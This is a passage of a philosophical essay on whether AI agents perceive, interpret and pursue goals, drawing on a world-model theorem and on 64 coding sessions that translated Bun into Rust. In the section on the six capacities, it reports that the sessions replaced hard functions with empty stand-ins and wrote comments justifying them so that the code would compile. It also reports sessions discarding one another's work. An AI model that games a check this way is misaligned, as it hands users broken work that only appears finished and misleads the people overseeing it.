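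√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 if the agent can handle sequences of 11 goals, and at most about 0.07 if it can handle sequences of 101. An agent therefore needs more accurate knowledge of the world to fail less often or handle longer tasks.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two mutually exclusive goals. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times. It can aim either for the door to open more than 30 times or for it to open 30 times or fewer, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot will usually choose the more likely result. We can move the dividing line up and down to find where the robot switches goals, and use that point to estimate how often the door opens.

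Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. They trained the agents on records of random moves, using longer records to make better agents. The estimates became more accurate as the agents learnt to achieve longer sequences of goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. Because of those failures, the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents.

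The result doesn't hold for an agent whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of its next action. Such an agent's choices can be perfect without revealing anything about the probabilities. The proof also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their world, and to less general agents.

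The term "world model" has several meanings, and not all of them imply an inner picture that the agent consults. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict what an action will do. Richens and colleagues mean only that an agent's choices contain enough information for someone to reconstruct the probabilities. They say they haven't shown what the agent knows or whether it uses this information to plan.

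The theorem shows that capable agents must carry a lot of information about their world, but it doesn't show that the information is for them, and for Kirk this limitation is decisive. The theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, however it works inside, so it would also apply to an enormous table listing an action for every goal and every history. An observer could work out from the table's entries how likely a sticky door was to open, just as an observer could compare the rows of Kirk's table robot and work out what taste contributes to its behaviour. But nothing inside the table would be assessing how likely the door was to open.

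Experiments that change an agent's inner states are better evidence. Richens and colleagues describe research in which scientists find the activity inside a network that represents some feature of its situation, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. They then alter that activity and check whether the network's moves change as they would if the board had changed. When this works, a separate part of the network's state is guiding its behaviour. Kirk's table robot has no such part. This result doesn't yet show that the network weighs one move against another.

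### A question about a picture

Many language models can answer questions about images. In a typical design, one part of the system divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model combines these numbers with the words of the question and produces an answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones.

If someone shows the model a photograph of a kitchen and asks how many cups there are, it may answer "three". If the person asks whether a toddler could reach the kettle, the model has to combine the kettle's position with the height of the worktop and information about how far toddlers can reach. The same picture can therefore contribute to many different answers, which is impossible for a smoke alarm. The model also composes its answers instead of looking them up in a store like the one in Block's machine, since no store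 of a practical size could cover every photograph and question.

This model describes the picture, and Kirk counts describing something as a way of using information. But he also says that a system that controls its behaviour must be able to tell what difference the behaviour makes. If the model says that there are three cups when there are four, it can't look again from another angle or find out that someone was left without tea. Its earlier words affect its later ones, so it can correct itself in the middle of an answer, but this is a very narrow kind of monitoring.

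The kitchen also isn't part of the model's own situation, though the model can describe it. The photograph might be ten years old, and nothing the model could do depends on whether the kettle is still there. A cat that sees a kettle steaming near its tail, by contrast, has to assess where it is and what to do. The model therefore seems to interpret information in Kirk's neutral sense but not to perceive in the full sense.

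### Sixty-four coding agents

When engineers connect the model to tools, it becomes a *language-model agent*. It can run commands, edit files and receive the results as new input, so its actions affect what it takes in next. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such agents at work in detail. Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many common memory-handling mistakes.

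The original contained 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, running up to about 64 sessions at once. Each session was a separate run of the model with its own context, the text available to it. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other sessions worked out how long the program needed to keep various pieces of memory and recorded this in a second file. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one session wrote the new version, two more looked for faults, and another made corrections.

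At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the translated program, which the system saved to files and divided among the sessions. Later, sessions proposed changes after receiving the error messages from failed tests. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. All the tests eventually passed on all six platforms, and Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any.

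The agents did more than respond to error messages. In one case, the new code passed memory to another part of the program that would release it later, but Rust was going to release it immediately. The compiler accepted this. A reviewing session, which saw only the changed code and none of the first session's reasoning, worked out that the other part would use the memory after it had been released and then release it again.

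Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success. His article is an engineer's account, not a controlled experiment. The blogger Willison (2026) found evidence in his copy of Anthropic's coding program that it was already using the unreleased version of Bun. This supports Sumner's claim that the translation went into use, but doesn't show how the agents produced it.

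### The six capacities in three systems

The table applies Kirk's six capacities to the agents in the artificial world, a model that answers one question about a picture, and a single session in the translation of Bun. The entries for the picture model are based on its design. The verdicts are not Kirk's, since his account of deciders does not cover these systems.

| Capacity | Agent in the artificial world | Picture model | Coding session |
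|---|---|---|---|
| Initiate and control behaviour using information | In a limited way. Its actions change the state of its world, and the new state affects its next action. | Hardly. It produces an answer but can't detect the answer's effects. | Yes, within its task. Sumner describes sessions changing code in response to errors and failed tests. |
| Acquire and retain information | Yes. Richens and colleagues recovered what it had learnt from its choices. | Briefly. The picture and question remain available while it answers. | Yes. It has its context, and can read the translation guide and other files. |
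| Interpret information | Little evidence. It receives the state of its world directly. | Yes, in the neutral sense. It can use one picture to answer different questions. | Yes, in the neutral sense. A reviewer found the memory fault from the code alone. |
| Assess its situation | Unclear. Its choices reflect probabilities, but the experiment doesn't show how it makes them. | No. It can describe the kitchen, but the kitchen isn't its own situation. | Partly. It can connect an error with the code and the guide, but may miss what other sessions are doing. |
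| Choose between courses of action | Its behaviour suggests so, but a table could produce the same choices. | It selects words, with no further course of action to compare. | Some evidence. Sessions found different ways to remove errors, though the workflow fixed the order of the main steps. |
| Have goals | It receives a goal and acts on it. Whether the goal is its own is unclear. | No clear evidence. Training makes it produce suitable answers. | It pursues a goal that someone else sets. Whether this is enough is open to dispute. |

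The coding session is the best candidate of the three. It also does fairly well on two of Kirsh's problems. Sessions recovered from thousands of failures, and they took advice. At one point they started replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins so that the program would compile, and writing long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing sessions to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification. He says the problem stopped within a few hours.

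There is less evidence about foresight and competing desires. Sumner chose to try three files before translating the rest, and to translate the whole program at once instead of bit by bit. When something went wrong with the process, he usually noticed it and asked Claude to change the instructions. So feedback changed the agents' code, but a human was responsible for many of the changes to the overall plan.

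The agents also got feedback only on what the tests covered. The new version had 19 known faults that the old one didn't. One came from an instruction placed inside a check. Zig carried out the instruction in every build of the program, but Rust removed it along with the check from the build meant for users. The developers' build worked properly, so it didn't reveal the mistake. Missing such a fault doesn't count against the agents perceiving, since a cat can't respond to a dog it can't detect either.

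### Are the goals only the user's?

One could object that a coding session has no goals of its own. Sumner wanted Bun in Rust, and the agents were his tools, as the horn is the farmer's tool for protecting hens. On this view, the error messages were information for Sumner, even though the agents handled most of them.

A goal can belong to someone who got it from somebody else. A builder may want to finish a wall only because a customer asked for one, but the goal is still his if it guides how he works, for example by making him look for other bricks when his delivery doesn't arrive. On Kirk's account, where a goal came from matters less than whether the system retains it, chooses means to it and notices when those means fail.

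Sumner had asked for everything to compile, and he meant that it should also work. For a time, the agents' empty stand-ins helped the code compile at the expense of making it work. Sumner's goal doesn't explain that behaviour, so something else must have guided it. But this could be less than a goal in Kirk's sense. A thermostat with a faulty dial also produces a temperature its owner doesn't want, and nobody thinks it has adopted a different aim.

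The experiment in which rats come to dislike their food could be adapted to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a session has learnt that one set of tests helps it find faults in a program's image-handling code, and another helps it find faults in the sound code. It then reads in a separate document that the project will drop images, but nobody tells it to change how it works. If it immediately stopped running the first set but kept running the second, its choice would depend on both what each action achieves and whether that result still matters. The experimenter would have to withhold the test results so that the session couldn't learn from them that its work was useless.

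Passing would be good evidence of a goal, but a little weaker than it is for rats. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people giving up pointless work, so a session might reproduce this pattern without weighing anything. To rule that out, researchers could look for the activity inside the model that represents the value of the image work, change it, and see whether the choice of tests also changes.

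Consciousness researchers have suggested similar standards. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues list agency among their indicators that a system might be conscious. They look for a system that learns from feedback and selects its outputs in pursuit of goals, especially one that can respond flexibly to competing goals. Another indicator is that a system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control. These indicators overlap with Kirk's requirements, but he would also want to know whether a language model's assessments and choices belong to the whole system.

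### Do the symbols mean anything to the machine?

Dretske raised a different objection in his 1985 lecture "Machines and the Mental", arguing that computers don't even add. When a calculator turns "7" and "5" into "12", the symbols stand for numbers to the person pressing the keys, but their meaning doesn't help explain what the calculator does. It would follow the same steps if people used those marks for something else. For a machine to be doing arithmetic, the meaning of the symbols would have to affect how it handled them.

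This objection works well against a simple calculator but less well against a reinforcement-learning agent. On Dretske's own later account of learning, rewards could give one of the agent's inner states a role in its actions because of what that state indicates, as with the rat's light-sensitive cell. The agent may then represent its surroundings by Dretske's standard, even if, by Kirk's standard, it never weighs up what to do.

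The coding session is harder to judge. The model was trained to predict text, so a state that helps predict the words "memory error" need not have acquired its role by indicating actual memory errors. Further training on programs that run or fail could change this, because success would then depend on the program and not just on what people tend to write about programs. On Dretske's view, we would have to know this training history before we could say what the session's inner states represent.

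For Kirk, one would have to know what the states do now. When a session reads that a function has failed, finds the cause, and changes the code until the function works, its states are connected to the function in a way that guides its actions. The function is part of the session's surroundings, much as a mouse is part of a cat's. Although the error message consists of words that people invented, the session can act on the program itself and get different results, which a calculator cannot do with the number seven.

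### The model, the session or the whole project

So far we have treated the coding session as the system, but one could ask the same questions about the model alone, the session together with its files and tools, or the whole project with its dozens of sessions. Kirk allows us to pick out systems in different ways, but the answers may depend on which system we pick.

The model alone is a poor candidate if "model" means the stored numbers that training produced. Those numbers stayed the same throughout the project while Bun changed from hour to hour, so they held no information about which of the 16,000 errors remained. They let a session interpret an error, but they don't interpret anything until someone runs the model.

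A session, by contrast, takes in the error, retains it while looking at the code, and uses both to make a change. Some of the sessions' memory was in outside files, and they depended on the translation guide, so critics may say that a session's real memory is there. But Kirk requires only enough retention to control some behaviour, and the session's context provides that without any files. By Sumner's count, the sessions together processed about 78 billion *tokens*, or pieces of text, as input and produced 690 million. About 72 billion of the input tokens were text that the system had already processed and was using again, which gives some idea of how much a session relies on earlier text.

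A system can also perceive in the full sense even if it has to look things up in a file. A session that must open a file to find out whether a test has failed is like Kirk's rabbitoid, which is still a decider even though it has to call up what it has seen.

If a session uses the translation guide, we could count the guide as part of the system or as something the system reads. A carpenter's list of measurements raises the same question, and the answer doesn't matter much as long as the carpenter can take in the measurements and decide where to cut. The list can't do this without her. Similarly, adding files to the session gives it more to use, but the files don't supply any interpretation or choice that the session lacks.

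The whole project has more information than any one session, but that information is less well integrated. About two minutes into the main translation, one session ran a command that set aside unfinished changes, another restored changes, and a third discarded changes. The sessions were undoing one another's work. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid such commands. The project contained all the information needed to see the problem, but the sessions didn't combine it into a joint assessment of what they were doing.

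Some of this separation was deliberate. Sumner kept the reviewing sessions from seeing the first session's reasoning because he thought an author, human or machine, would be too ready to approve its own work. The sessions resemble the two halves of a split-brain patient, which can give different answers, except that the sessions shared files instead of a body. Kirk's discussion of such patients suggests considering each session separately. The project as a whole is more like France, because it gathered information and changed course partly through a person who understood what it was for.

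Despite Sumner's role, the sessions differ from the puppeteers' giant, whose operators decide everything it says and does. Sumner decided that there should be a translation and how to organise it, but he didn't decide how to fix each of the 16,000 errors, and he probably never knew how most of them were fixed. If anyone or anything interpreted those errors and chose between ways of fixing them, it was the sessions.

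A single session is therefore the most plausible perceiver in the project, though only while it runs and only in relation to the files, commands and test results it can affect. The evidence for integration is still thin. Finding and fixing a fault shows that information about the fault can guide one kind of action. Stronger evidence would be a session using the same information for an unrelated purpose that nobody had mentioned, such as postponing a change elsewhere because the faulty function was about to be removed. Sumner's account contains no clear example of this, but he was trying to translate a program and had no reason to look for one.
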